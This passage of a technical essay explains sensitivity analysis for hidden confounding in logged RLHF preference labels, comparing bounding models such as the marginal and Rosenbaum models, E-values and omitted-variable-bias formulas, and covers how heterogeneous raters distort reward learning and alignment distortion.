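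The problem can be much worse when a log contains several prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, each has a pair that appears in half of its sessions, and the first response wins every comparison on one prompt and none on the other. With Γ = 4, the earlier method can give all labels a weight of 2.5 on the first prompt and 0.625 on the second, which makes the average win rate 0.8. Swapping the weights makes it 0.2. But the log shows that the prompts are equally common. Once the weights have to average 1 within each prompt, the win rates can only be 1 and 0, and their average is exactly 0.5. Dorn and Guo make the same point for treatment effects, which stay identified under any Γ if the recorded data predict the outcome perfectly.

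They also give an example in which a recorded variable, normally distributed with standard deviation σ, shifts a numerical outcome. With Γ = 2, the sharp interval for the average outcome extends 0.27 on either side of zero, whatever σ is. The earlier interval extends at least 0.27 × √(σ² + 1) on either side, so it grows without limit as the recorded variable explains more of the outcome. An analyst who used the earlier interval might conclude that a tiny amount of confounding could overturn a result, when the interval was wide only because the method treated recorded differences as hidden ones.

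To remove the contradictions, the weights must reproduce the population average of every function of the recorded data, which gives infinitely many constraints. Tan identified these constraints in 2006 but thought imposing them all was intractable. Dorn and Guo proved that imposing just one of them is enough.

Their argument depends on the form of the worst case. The average outcome is highest when the highest outcomes for each prompt get the weight w₊ and the rest get w₋. Because the average weight must be 1, the share of outcomes above the cutoff is 1/(1 + Γ). This share is the same for every prompt because e cancels. With Γ = 4, the larger weight goes to the top 20% of outcomes for each prompt for the upper bound, and to the bottom 20% for the lower bound.

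Dorn and Guo's quantile balancing method builds on this result. It first estimates the cutoff for each value of the recorded data. It then searches the permitted weights as before, but keeps only those under which the estimated cutoffs have the same weighted average as under the nominal propensities. The interval converges to the sharp one if the cutoff estimates are good. Poor estimates make it too wide rather than too narrow, at least in large samples.

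In small samples, confidence intervals can cover the true range less often than their stated level. In simulations with 500 observations and Γ = 2, Dorn and Guo built 90% confidence intervals for the whole range of possible effects. When the outcome depended linearly on the recorded data, the version that estimated cutoffs by linear regression covered the range only 85.4% of the time. A version based on random forests covered it 95.5% of the time, and the earlier method covered it 100% of the time.

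An analyst who can estimate e and μ for each prompt and pair doesn't need quantile balancing for preference labels, because the max and min formulas already impose the constraint. Published formulas, however, should be applied to these labels with care. Dorn and Guo's theorem about the sharp bounds covers discrete outcomes, but the guarantees for their estimator assume continuous ones. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives the bounds as the sum of two weighted averages, one over outcomes at or below the cutoff and one over outcomes at or above it. Almost no continuous outcomes fall exactly on the cutoff, but a large share of binary labels do, and the formula counts those twice. For the expert example with Γ = 2, it would give a lower bound of 1.755 on a probability whose sharp lower bound is 0.67. Hess and colleagues'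 estimator explicitly assumes a continuous density near the cutoff, so it isn't meant for binary labels.

The max and min formulas can give an interval that is too narrow or in the wrong place if the model used to estimate μ is wrong, and Dorn and Guo's guarantee about poorly estimated cutoffs does not cover this. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) gives bounds for the medical setting that are conservative in large samples if either the propensity model or the model of the average outcome is right, even when the model of the cutoffs is wrong.

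### From pairs to a policy

A policy's value is an average of win rates, so averaging the pairs' lower bounds in the same way gives a lower bound on that value, and averaging their upper bounds gives an upper bound. Hess and colleagues use this construction for policies that choose among any number of treatments.

Suppose the new policy gives the technical answer 90% of the time and the plain one otherwise, while the reference policy always gives the plain answer. When both give the plain answer, the win rate is 0.5 by symmetry. With Γ = 4, the policy value is at least 0.9 × 0.4875 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.489 and at most 0.9 × 0.8625 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.826. The true value is 0.59.

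Averages of this kind are always valid, but they may not be sharp. Each pair's lower bound is attained in a world with a particular hidden confounder, and the average is attainable only if one world attains all the lower bounds at once. Bounds for different prompts don't conflict, because the model allows the confounder to behave differently for each prompt. This assumption is permissive, since a real trait such as expertise would probably shift verdicts in the same direction on many medical prompts, and the model doesn't use that information.

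Within a single prompt, whether the extreme values can occur together depends on how many pairs the log contains. Dorn and Guo proved that they can with two treatments. This was not obvious, because the same isn't expected to hold in a closely related model. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* extends their argument to a wider class of models. *Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (2023) similarly shows that when a yes-or-no treatment is given in two successive periods, the bounds for all four treatment sequences can hold at once. But Bruns-Smith and Zhou report that with more than two options in a single choice, the extremes cannot generally occur together.

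An invented example shows why, and how much it can matter. Suppose each session compares one of three technical answers with the same plain answer. Each pair appears in a third of sessions, and the technical answer wins 78% of the comparisons in each pair. The new policy gives the three technical answers equally often, and the reference policy always gives the plain one. With Γ = 4, w₋ is 0.5, and the lower bound for each pair is 0.78 × 0.5 = 0.39, so the averaged lower bound on the policy value is also 0.39.

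For one pair to have a win rate of 0.39, every rater who would choose its technical answer must have a two-thirds chance of seeing that pair, the highest chance that Γ allows. If all three pairs were at this lower bound, a rater who would choose two of the technical answers would have a two-thirds chance of seeing each of those two pairs. This is impossible because each session shows only one pair, so the chances cannot add up to more than 1. Each rater could therefore choose the technical answer in at most one pair, and the three win rates could total no more than 1. Three win rates of 0.39 total 1.17, so the pairs cannot all be at their lower bounds at once.

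The lowest possible policy value is 0.503 when we minimise over all three pairs together and require each rater's propensities to add up to 1. This minimum occurs when about half the raters like one of the technical answers and the other half like two. The averaged bound of 0.39 leaves open the possibility that hidden confounding makes the new policy worse than the reference, but the joint bound rules this out for any confounder within the limit.

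Hess and colleagues describe their averaged bounds as sharp for any number of treatments. Their proof takes the supremum for each treatment separately and averages the results, but it doesn't show that a single confounder can produce all the suprema at once, and in the three-pair example no confounder can. Their bounds remain valid, so a policy that looks good under them is at least that good if Γ is large enough, but some good policies will look doubtful. This problem affects language models more than a choice between two drugs, because language models spread their probability over many responses to the same prompt. The joint calculation also becomes harder as responses are added, since each new pair doubles the number of combinations of verdicts a rater might hold.

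### A theorem from treatment studies

The formulas for binary labels apply Dorn and Guo's general theorem, with the appearance of a response pair in place of a treatment and the rater's choice in place of a health outcome. The theorem requires overlap and an outcome with a finite average. Preference labels always have a finite average, so the mathematics carries over unchanged. But Dorn and Guo proved the theorem with treatment effects in mind, and the preference numbers here come from invented examples, so those numbers don't indicate how wide the bounds would be for a real set of labels.

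In May 2026, Frauen and colleagues still listed sensitivity analysis and partial identification of preference data as a research opportunity for cases where the standard assumptions fail. They considered hidden confounding a particular danger when responses or annotations are missing for reasons related to the missing values. They cited one existing remedy, in which Xia and colleagues try to remove the bias with an instrumental variable, a variable that affects which responses people see but has no other effect on their verdicts. This requires a different assumption, and a log may not contain such a variable.

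The closest later work appears to be *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (July 2026). It questions the usual assumption that each pair has one stable preference probability and that disagreement between raters is noise around it. It proposes instead that shifts in raters' states explain some of the labels, and it describes patterns in the data that would support or weaken this hypothesis. A developer could use such patterns to find out whether there is a problem, but would still need a limit such as Γ to find out how far the problem could move a policy's estimated value.

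## Other ways to limit a hidden confounder

The marginal sensitivity model compares each rater with the average, must allow for the most extreme rater, and sets no limit on how much the hidden trait affects verdicts. Other models change one or more of these features. Statisticians and economists built them for treatments such as drugs and job training, so the applications below to preference data are invented. Most reuse the expert example, in which the observed win rate is 0.78 and the true win rate is 0.60.

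### Comparing two raters

Rosenbaum's model, which dates from 1987, compares two raters with the same recorded data. If their hidden traits are u and u′, their odds of seeing the pair can differ by a factor of at most Γ_R:

1/Γ_R ≤ [e(u) / (1 − e(u))] / [e(u′) / (1 − e(u′))] ≤ Γ_R.

In the expert example, the Rosenbaum ratio is 16 and the marginal Γ is 4. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments*, explain the difference geometrically. On a logarithmic scale, Rosenbaum's model limits the distance between the two most extreme raters, like a diameter, and the marginal model limits each rater's distance from the average, like a radius. Doubling a distance on this scale squares the ratio, so a marginal limit of 4 implies a Rosenbaum limit of 16. But a Rosenbaum limit of 16 guarantees only a marginal limit of 16, because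 the average may lie very close to one of the extremes.

Unlike the marginal Γ, the Rosenbaum ratio doesn't depend on the mix of raters, so Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen recommend Rosenbaum's model for checking whether any hidden trait could overturn a result. They prefer the marginal model when the analyst has a particular trait in mind and knows something about how common it is.

Under Rosenbaum's model for a binary label, the odds of choosing the technical answer differ by a factor of at most Γ_R between raters who saw the pair and raters who did not. With Γ_R = 16, the win rate lies between 0.481 and 0.881, a slightly wider range than the marginal model's 0.488 to 0.863. The lower bound reaches one half at Γ_R = 12.6, which is the square of the marginal model's threshold of 3.55. Both thresholds describe the same worst case, so the larger number does not mean the result is more robust.

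*Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) showed that Rosenbaum's bounds are almost always too wide when a hidden trait matters more for some recorded data than for others. Expertise would probably behave like this, since a doctor's training affects medical conversations more than requests for recipes. A single Γ_R large enough for the medical prompts would allow just as much confounding in the recipe requests. Rosenbaum's model is also harder to combine with an instrumental variable, and *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (2026) leaves sharp bounds for that combination to future work.

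### Allowing a few extreme raters

A worst-case limit can be infinite even when there is little confounding overall. Jin, Ren and Zhou (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models*, give an example in which the hidden trait is normally distributed and the log odds of treatment rise in proportion to it. However large Γ is, some people fall outside it, so the marginal model gives no informative range. Jin and colleagues instead limit the average of f applied to the odds ratio between nominal and true propensity, where f is a convex function that is zero when the ratio is 1. This average must be at most ρ for each value of the recorded data. The choice of f determines how heavily large departures from 1 count.

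Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, average over the recorded data as well. They limit the mean square of W = e/e(u), the weight that corrects a label for the hidden trait:

E[ W² | pair shown ] ≤ Σ.

Because W averages 1, Σ − 1 is a limit on its variance. Zhang and Zhao's solution assumes a continuous outcome, but for one pair and a binary label a standard inequality for correlations gives

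|g − μ| ≤ √(Σ − 1) × √(μ(1 − μ)),

and the win rate must also stay within the worst-case bounds of 0.39 and 0.89.

Suppose that 98% of raters see the pair in half of their sessions, 1% see it in 95% and 1% see it in 5%. To allow for the unusual raters, the marginal model needs a Γ of 19, which gives an interval from 0.41 to 0.88. The average limit needs a Σ of only 1.085 and gives 0.66 to 0.89, so the technical answer has a majority throughout the interval. Both intervals are still much wider than necessary. Because only 2% of raters are unusual, the observed win rate could be off by at most 0.9 percentage points, but neither model takes their rarity into account.

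Averaging doesn't help in the expert example, where no rater is unusual. Experts need a weight of 0.625 and other raters a weight of 2.5, so Σ is 1.5625. The resulting interval, 0.47 to 0.89, is wider than the marginal model's.

*Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) uses a limit of this kind to evaluate policies and recommends it when confounding is severe in a small region and slight elsewhere. A chatbot's memory might produce this pattern if it strongly shaped the answers of a few long-term users. But a limit averaged over all prompts can hold even if one topic is badly confounded. A developer who wants to know how a policy performs on medical questions would need a separate limit for those questions.

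Huang and Pimentel (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators results in more informative bounds*, replace Σ with a number between 0 and 1. Their R² is the share of the variance in the true weights that the estimated weights miss:

R² = 1 − var(estimated weights) / var(true weights).

Under the R² model, a hidden confounder in a study of fish consumption and blood mercury would need an R² of at least 0.57 to make the estimated effect statistically insignificant. The scale is convenient, but the model does not cover uniform estimated weights. In the expert example, every label gets an estimated weight of 2, so the variance of the estimated weights is zero and R² is 1 for any amount of confounding. The model suits logs in which the nominal propensities vary substantially.

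### When a trait barely affects verdicts

Suppose the hidden trait is subscription type instead of expertise. Subscribers see the pair in 80% of their sessions and other users in 20%, but subscribers prefer the technical answer only 2 percentage points more often. The error in the win rate is then only 0.3 × 0.02, or 0.6 percentage points. Every model discussed so far still gives the same interval for subscription as for expertise, because each limits only how strongly the trait is related to which pairs raters see. Huang and Pimentel note that their own model and the marginal one in effect assume that the trait is as closely related to the outcome as possible.

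Economists have long studied how much a regression changes when it leaves out a relevant variable, an error they call omitted-variable bias. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extended this work from linear regression to a wide class of causal estimates, including average potential outcomes. They express the bias as a product of four factors. For a single win rate, the same reasoning gives

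|g − μ| = |ρ| × √R_Y² × √(Σ − 1) × √(μ(1 − μ)).

R_Y² is the share of the variance in verdicts that the trait explains among raters who saw the pair. Here Σ is the actual mean square of the weights, and ρ is the correlation between the weights and the win rates of the trait groups. The last factor is the standard deviation of the labels, which the log provides.

Expertise explains 34% of the variance in verdicts, and ρ is −1 because there are only two groups. The formula gives 0.58 × 0.75 × 0.414 = 0.18, exactly the error in the example. An analyst who made no assumption about verdicts would set R_Y² and |ρ| to 1 and get an error of up to 0.31. For subscription, R_Y² is below 0.04%, and the formula correctly gives 0.006.

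Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that limits on the worst-case odds are much stronger assumptions than necessary, because the bias depends only on averages. Their approach can also use outside evidence about verdicts, such as a survey showing that subscribers and other users like similar answers. But the analyst has to defend a second number, R_Y². If it is set too low, the interval may miss the true win rate even when the assumption about what raters see is correct. Zhang and Zhao point out that when a model describes the confounder in more detail, the observed data often partly determine the extra parameters, so the analyst cannot choose them freely.

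Shares of variance are also easy to misjudge for binary labels, and a small share can allow a large gap between groups. Experts and others differ by 60 percentage points in how often they prefer the technical answer, yet expertise explains only about a third of the variance, because individual verdicts vary widely within each group. With the same mix of raters, assuming that a trait explains at most 10% of the variance still allows a 33-point gap.

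Knowing the direction of the confounding also helps. *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations* (Freidling and Zhao, 2023) uses correlations, which keep their sign, instead of shares of variance. Its results concern linear effects on continuous outcomes, but the same idea applies here. If a developer is confident that experts see more technical answers and also like them more, the observed win rate can only be too high. With an error of at most 0.18, an observed win rate of 0.78 then means the true rate is between 0.60 and 0.78.

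*Sense and Sensitivity Analysis* (Veitch and Zaveri, 2020) also uses two parameters, one for treatment and one for outcome. The treatment parameter, α, is the difference between the average true propensity of people who received the treatment and that of people who did not. For expertise this is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. The outcome parameter is the share of previously unexplained variance that the confounder accounts for. The paper's Austen plot shows every combination of the two that would produce a given level of bias. Making one requires only predictions from models of any kind that the analyst has already fitted.

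Veitch and Zaveri assume that true propensities follow a beta distribution and that the average outcome changes linearly with the log odds of treatment, which gives a single bias for each combination. The method therefore estimates the bias under one kind of confounder, whereas the marginal model bounds the bias for every confounder within the limit. The linear assumption also fits preference labels poorly, because a straight line in the log odds eventually predicts win rates below 0 or above 1.

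### The bounding factor and the E-value

Ratios are another way to limit both sides. Suppose half the raters compare response A with a baseline response and the other half compare response B with the same baseline. A wins 78% of its comparisons and B wins 52%, so the observed risk ratio is 1.5. A developer wants to know whether A is better or whether its raters were easier to please.

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe the hidden confounder with two risk ratios. In this setting, RR_S measures how differently the trait is distributed between the two groups. It is the largest ratio, over the trait's values, between the frequency among raters who saw A and the frequency among raters who saw B. RR_J measures the trait's effect on judgement, as the largest ratio between two trait groups' chances of preferring the same response to the baseline.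 Ding and VanderWeele proved that

true risk ratio ≥ observed risk ratio / F, where F = RR_S × RR_J / (RR_S + RR_J − 1).

F is called the bounding factor. The inequality holds for any number of hidden traits with any distribution, and some confounder makes it an equality.

If experts are 80% of the raters who saw A and 20% of those who saw B, RR_S is 4. If experts prefer A to the baseline 90% of the time and others prefer it 30% of the time, RR_J is at least 3. With RR_J equal to 3, F is 2 and the true risk ratio could be as low as 0.75, so expertise could reverse the ranking. The ranking does reverse if experts also prefer B to the baseline 90% of the time and others prefer it 42.5% of the time. B's win rate among the raters who saw it is then 52%, as observed, but in a population that is half experts its true win rate is 66%, compared with 60% for A.

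The E-value summarises this calculation in one number. It is the smallest value that RR_S and RR_J could both have and still explain away the observed ratio:

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)) = 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37.

If both ratios for a trait are below 2.37, the trait cannot account for A's whole lead. One ratio can be below 2.37 if the other is far enough above it, but neither can be below 1.5.

For preference labels, the E-value depends on whether the developer counts wins or losses. A loses 22% of its comparisons and B loses 48%, so the risk ratio for losses is 2.18 and the E-value is 3.79. Counting wins gives a different E-value because the ratio between the two chances of winning differs from the ratio between the chances of losing. Both E-values are correct, and a confounder must meet the conditions set by both to explain the result away.

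Bradley–Terry rewards are also easy to misuse because they are log odds. The odds ratio between A and B is 3.27, and putting it directly into the E-value formula gives 6.0. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends first taking the square root of the odds ratio when the outcome is common, which reduces the E-value to 3.0.

Ding and VanderWeele explain that "without assumptions" means without assumptions about the structure of the confounder. Anyone who concludes from an E-value of 2.37 that a result is safe still assumes that no real trait is that strong. Because the ratios compare the most extreme groups, a confounder with many levels, such as a combination of language, profession and age, may exceed 2.37 more easily than a single yes-or-no trait.

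Critics worry that researchers report E-values without thinking about particular confounders. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 516 E-values in 87 papers, but only 14 of the papers concluded that residual confounding probably threatened any of their main findings. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, replied that almost any quantitative tool can be misused, and they called for reporting guidelines. They pointed out that 52 of the 69 comparison papers, which had no E-values, did not discuss unmeasured confounding. That is a good reason to keep sensitivity analysis, but it doesn't show that calculating an E-value helps researchers judge confounding better.

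Omitted-variable-bias models have a similar summary, the robustness value, which Cinelli and Hazlett introduced for linear regression in 2020. Their formula, as restated by Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, is

|bias| = √(R_Y² × R_D² / (1 − R_D²)) × sd(Y) / sd(D).

R_D² is the share of the variation in treatment that the confounder explains, and R_Y² is the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains after adjusting for treatment. The standard deviations are those of treatment after adjusting for recorded data, and of the outcome after adjusting for both recorded data and treatment. The robustness value is the equal share of both that a confounder would have to explain to reduce the estimate to zero. For A's 26-point lead, it is 25%. Expertise explains 36% of the variation in which response raters saw and 22%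 of the remaining variation in verdicts, which produces a bias of 32 points. Subtracting this bias from A's lead puts B ahead by 6 points, which matches the true win rates.

### Raters who give many labels

Suppose a service gives each user one of two models according to subscription type, and every user votes many times. The trait behind the assignment can help explain why some users vote for their model more often than others do, but not why the same user votes for it on one prompt and against it on the next. Strezhnev showed that ordinary robustness values don't account for this distinction and can make a result look more sensitive to a hidden confounder than it is.

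The correction depends on η², the share of the remaining variance in outcomes that lies between groups. In an analysis of how exposure to rising sea levels affects views on climate policy, everyone in a county had the same exposure measure. Only 32% of the remaining variance lay between counties, so Strezhnev's correction raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%. If each rater in the comparison of A and B had given many labels on only one of the responses, and 30% of the remaining variance lay between raters, the robustness value would rise from 25% to 40%.

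The correction removes from the scale the variation that no fixed trait of a rater could explain, but it doesn't reduce the bias that a given confounder causes. It applies only if each rater stays with one model. In many preference datasets, raters judge several models, so a developer can compare the same rater's verdicts on each. The user's task that day could also affect both the responses and the verdict, and it is not a fixed trait.

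Clustering matters in other sensitivity models too. Strezhnev credits Hansen, Rosenbaum and Small (2014) with a similar finding for Rosenbaum's model. In *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025), Huang, Ben-Michael and colleagues developed marginal and variance-based models for treatments given to whole groups, and applied them to hospitals certified for nursing quality.

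### Matching the model to the data

A different limit is needed when users choose whether to give feedback. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (Bjelac, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) extends the omitted-variable-bias formula to outcomes that are recorded for only some people. The analyst limits how much of the outcome the trait explains and how much the trait changes the weights that correct for missing outcomes. The bound assumes that the trait does not affect treatment, so it would suit voluntary votes on randomly chosen pairs, but not a log where what users see is also confounded.

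| Preference data | Suitable model | What the analyst must limit |
|---|---|---|
| Many raters see the same pairs, and the suspected trait's frequency is roughly known | Marginal sensitivity model | Odds of seeing the pair, relative to the average |
| Many raters see the same pairs, but the mix of raters is unknown | Rosenbaum's model | Odds ratio between any two raters |
| Memory or profiles strongly affect the responses of a few users | Average or divergence limit | Average departure of the weights or odds ratios from 1 |
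| Nominal propensities vary widely | Huang and Pimentel's variance-based model | Share of variance in the true weights that the estimated weights miss |
| Different raters compare two responses with the same baseline | Bounding factor | Two risk ratios, one for what raters see and one for judgement |
| Outside evidence shows how much a trait affects verdicts | Omitted-variable-bias model | Influence on what raters see, and share of variance explained in verdicts |
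| Each rater sees only one model and gives many labels | Omitted-variable-bias model with Strezhnev's correction | The same two quantities, counting only differences between raters for verdicts |
| Raters see random pairs but choose whether to vote | Bjelac and colleagues' selection model | Influence on verdicts and on who votes |

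## What comparisons leave unknown even without confounding

If a developer shows the technical and plain answers to a random sample of people, the labels identify the true win rate, which is 0.60 in the expert example. The labels don't show whether the technical answer makes people more satisfied on average, because a binary choice records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly.

Suppose utility, or satisfaction with an answer, runs from 0 to 1, and people always choose the answer that satisfies them more. If the 60% who choose the technical answer barely care which answer they get and the other 40% care as much as possible, the technical answer lowers average utility by nearly 0.4 compared with the alternative. If those strengths are reversed, it raises average utility by nearly 0.6, even though the labels are the same.

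*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly and harms the students who need the money.

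In this example, family income is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning information that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Unlike a hidden confounder, it need not affect which responses raters see, so random assignment does not remove it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even with unlimited data, no deterministic method can always rank responses by average utility from comparisons alone. Their proof assumes that people always choose what they prefer. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for noisy choices, including those that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, when the labels are anonymous.

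### Fitting one reward to mixed raters

When raters differ, a single Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues showed. The name comes from a voting rule, and here it means a response's average win rate against the other responses in the data. This ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, who rate summaries of different lengths:

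| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

If each type chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary gets the highest reward although it has the lowest average utility. A preference of 1 unit gives a 73% chance of choosing the better summary, and a preference of 4 units gives 98%. The stronger preference is four times as large but moves the probability only about twice as far from one half, so the reward gives strong preferences too little weight.

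The reward gap in this example is only 0.013, so RLHF would barely change the policy. Starting from equal probabilities with a penalty weight of 1, RLHF would give the medium summary 33.6% of the time, whereas the best policy for average utility would give it 26.4%.

The two rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response's utility, independently across responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that average utility is not always the better target, since a few people with extreme preferences can strongly influence it.

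The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer chooses to compare. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two responses have average utilities of 4.5 and 5. When a third response's share of the sampled responses rises from 2% to 4%, the worse of the two replaces the better one at the top of the ranking. Shirali and colleagues also estimated political groups' utilities from their answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option was sampled could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. These were opinion surveys rather than judgments of chatbot answers, but they suggest that the problem also occurs outside contrived cases.

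Even with random assignment, the fitted rewards can depend on how often each response appears, which the developer chooses. That choice doesn't change the win rate for each pair, but there may be no set of rewards that reproduces all the win rates. In that case, the fit gives more weight to frequent pairs, as Pukdee and colleagues identified.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which fits a range of scores to each response instead of one. In a test on HH-RLHF, the responses explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 for the two sets combined. The method can therefore detect mixed objectives without a record of which objective each label served. It does not overcome the impossibility result, because it relies on assumptions about the scores, such as that they vary independently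 between responses.

### How much average utility a policy can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the learned policy's average utility, in the worst case over possible populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means the learned policy could provide as little as half the average utility of the best one.

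In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). β measures how reliably choices follow utility and is unrelated to the penalty weight in RLHF, which is also written β. If a user chooses a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 in 1% of cases, β is ln 99, or about 4.6.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

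(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

when there are many possible responses. At β = ln 99 this is about 2.34.

The proof constructs a population in which every comparison is a coin toss. A minority gets utility 1 from one special response and nothing from the others. The majority gets a small utility ε from each ordinary response and nothing from the special one. The minority's share p is chosen so that its strong preference exactly balances the majority's weak one:

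p(σ(β) − ½) = (1 − p)(σ(βε) − ½).

With β = ln 99 and ε = 0.1, the minority is 18.7% of the population. The special response has an average utility of 0.187 and each ordinary response has 0.081, a ratio of 2.3. But raters split 50–50 on every pair, so the labels don't show which response is special. A method can only guess, and with many responses it will almost always guess wrong. As ε shrinks towards zero, the ratio rises to the bound.

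The bound comes from the curvature of the choice formula. Weak preferences change choice probabilities by more per unit of utility than strong ones do. The bound is the ratio of the formula's slope at zero to its average slope from 0 to β.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound exactly. It is designed to find a policy that no permitted rival would beat in more than half of comparisons. Such a policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues showed that its own average utility must therefore be at least 1/2.34, or 43%, of that maximum when β is ln 99. The guarantee holds for any population, any reference policy and any way of sampling pairs that gives every pair some chance of appearing.

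RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have weaker guarantees. If the policy may move any distance from its starting point, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, which is roughly twice the minimum. If the two responses in each pair are also drawn independently, this distortion is at most the square of the minimum, which is 5.5 at β = ln 99.

A limit on how far the policy may move can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with β. In an example adapted from the proof, 3.4% of users like only response B. The others get utility 1 from C, 0.22 from A and nothing from B. Nearly all comparisons are against C, and B beats C slightly more often than A does (4.33% versus 4.28% of the time), so B gets a higher reward than A. If the starting model almost never gives C and the policy may not move far from it, the policy must mostly give A or B. Giving B yields an average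 utility of 0.034, about a sixth of what A yields. But the rewards of A and B are so close that the policy would move fully to B only if the penalty were very weak.

This failure depends on a mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues later analysed how the mismatch affects RLHF with clipped rewards and judged RLHF more favourably, calling it "a decent utilitarian aligner".

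RLHF's distortion has no upper limit if the two responses in a pair are drawn in a correlated way. Gölz and colleagues construct a chain of responses in which each one narrowly beats its predecessor but has a lower average utility. Three equally common groups of users each start with a utility of one third. At each step, the group that likes the current response most loses all its utility, and the other two groups each gain slightly less than half that amount. With β = ln 99, the second, third and fourth responses beat their predecessors 50.7%, 51.9% and 54.3% of the time, while average utility falls from 0.33 to 0.27. If raters almost always compare neighbours in the chain, the fitted rewards rise at every step, and RLHF chooses the last response. With a long enough chain, the last response's average utility can be arbitrarily close to zero.

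Every win rate between neighbours in this chain is correct, but none of them shows that the fourth response would win only 44% of direct comparisons with the first. A developer who compared each new model only with its immediate predecessor could face the same problem. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Arena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to its votes and deliberately collects more comparisons for new and highly ranked models.

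### What richer feedback recovers

**Rankings of three responses.** Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that ternary preferences, which cover three responses at once, are necessary when raters differ in unrecorded ways. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) likewise concludes that identifying the mix of rater types requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise labels.

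Full rankings can distinguish populations that pairwise comparisons cannot. Suppose half the raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone ranked at random. But the full rankings differ, because B never comes first in the divided population and comes first a third of the time in the random one.

The training method must also use the information about rater types in each person's set of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues showed that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and Nash learning when each user compares several pairs, because these methods ignore which labels came from the same person. Splitting rankings into separate pairs before training would also discard this information.

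**Labels from every type of user.** Shirali and colleagues showed that average utility becomes identifiable if one member of each user type labels every pair and all types choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. Their method uses only the pairs on which all types agree. For one type, the odds of choosing y over y′ are e^(u(y) − u(y′)). Multiplying the odds for all types gives the odds that a unanimous panel chooses y:

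P(all choose y) / P(all choose y′) = e^(sum of the utility differences).

The logarithm of these odds, divided by the number of types, is the difference in average utility. In the summary example, the medium summary beats the long one 50.3% of the time in ordinary comparisons. But when one member of each type votes and all three agree, they choose the long summary 73% of the time, which correctly indicates that it has the higher average utility.

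Only 9% of the panels in that example would be unanimous, so the method would discard 91% of the data. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any loss function of this kind that trains the policy directly and finds the best policy must ignore pairs on which raters disagree. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids discarding this data but takes more computation and memory.

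The unanimity method was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts and responses, with labels from three simulated rater types who preferred different response lengths. The reward model's agreement with the true average utility rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the DPO policy's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. The simulation redrew each panel's choices until all three types agreed, so these gains do not account for the extra labels needed to reach agreement.

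A less demanding option is to record which pairs of labels came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much utility differences vary between users, then partly correct DPO for that variation. Both approaches infer the strength of a rater's preferences from the consistency of their labels, so a careless rater with strong preferences would look nearly indifferent.

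**Repeated labels and abstention.** Disagreement can also have different causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate stable differences between raters from momentary variation and from cases where a rater has no preference but must choose anyway. They code a choice of the first response as +1 and of the second as −1, and define three quantities for each pair:

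- μ is the average choice, equal to twice the win rate minus 1.
- τ is the variance between raters in their own average choices, and measures persistent disagreement.
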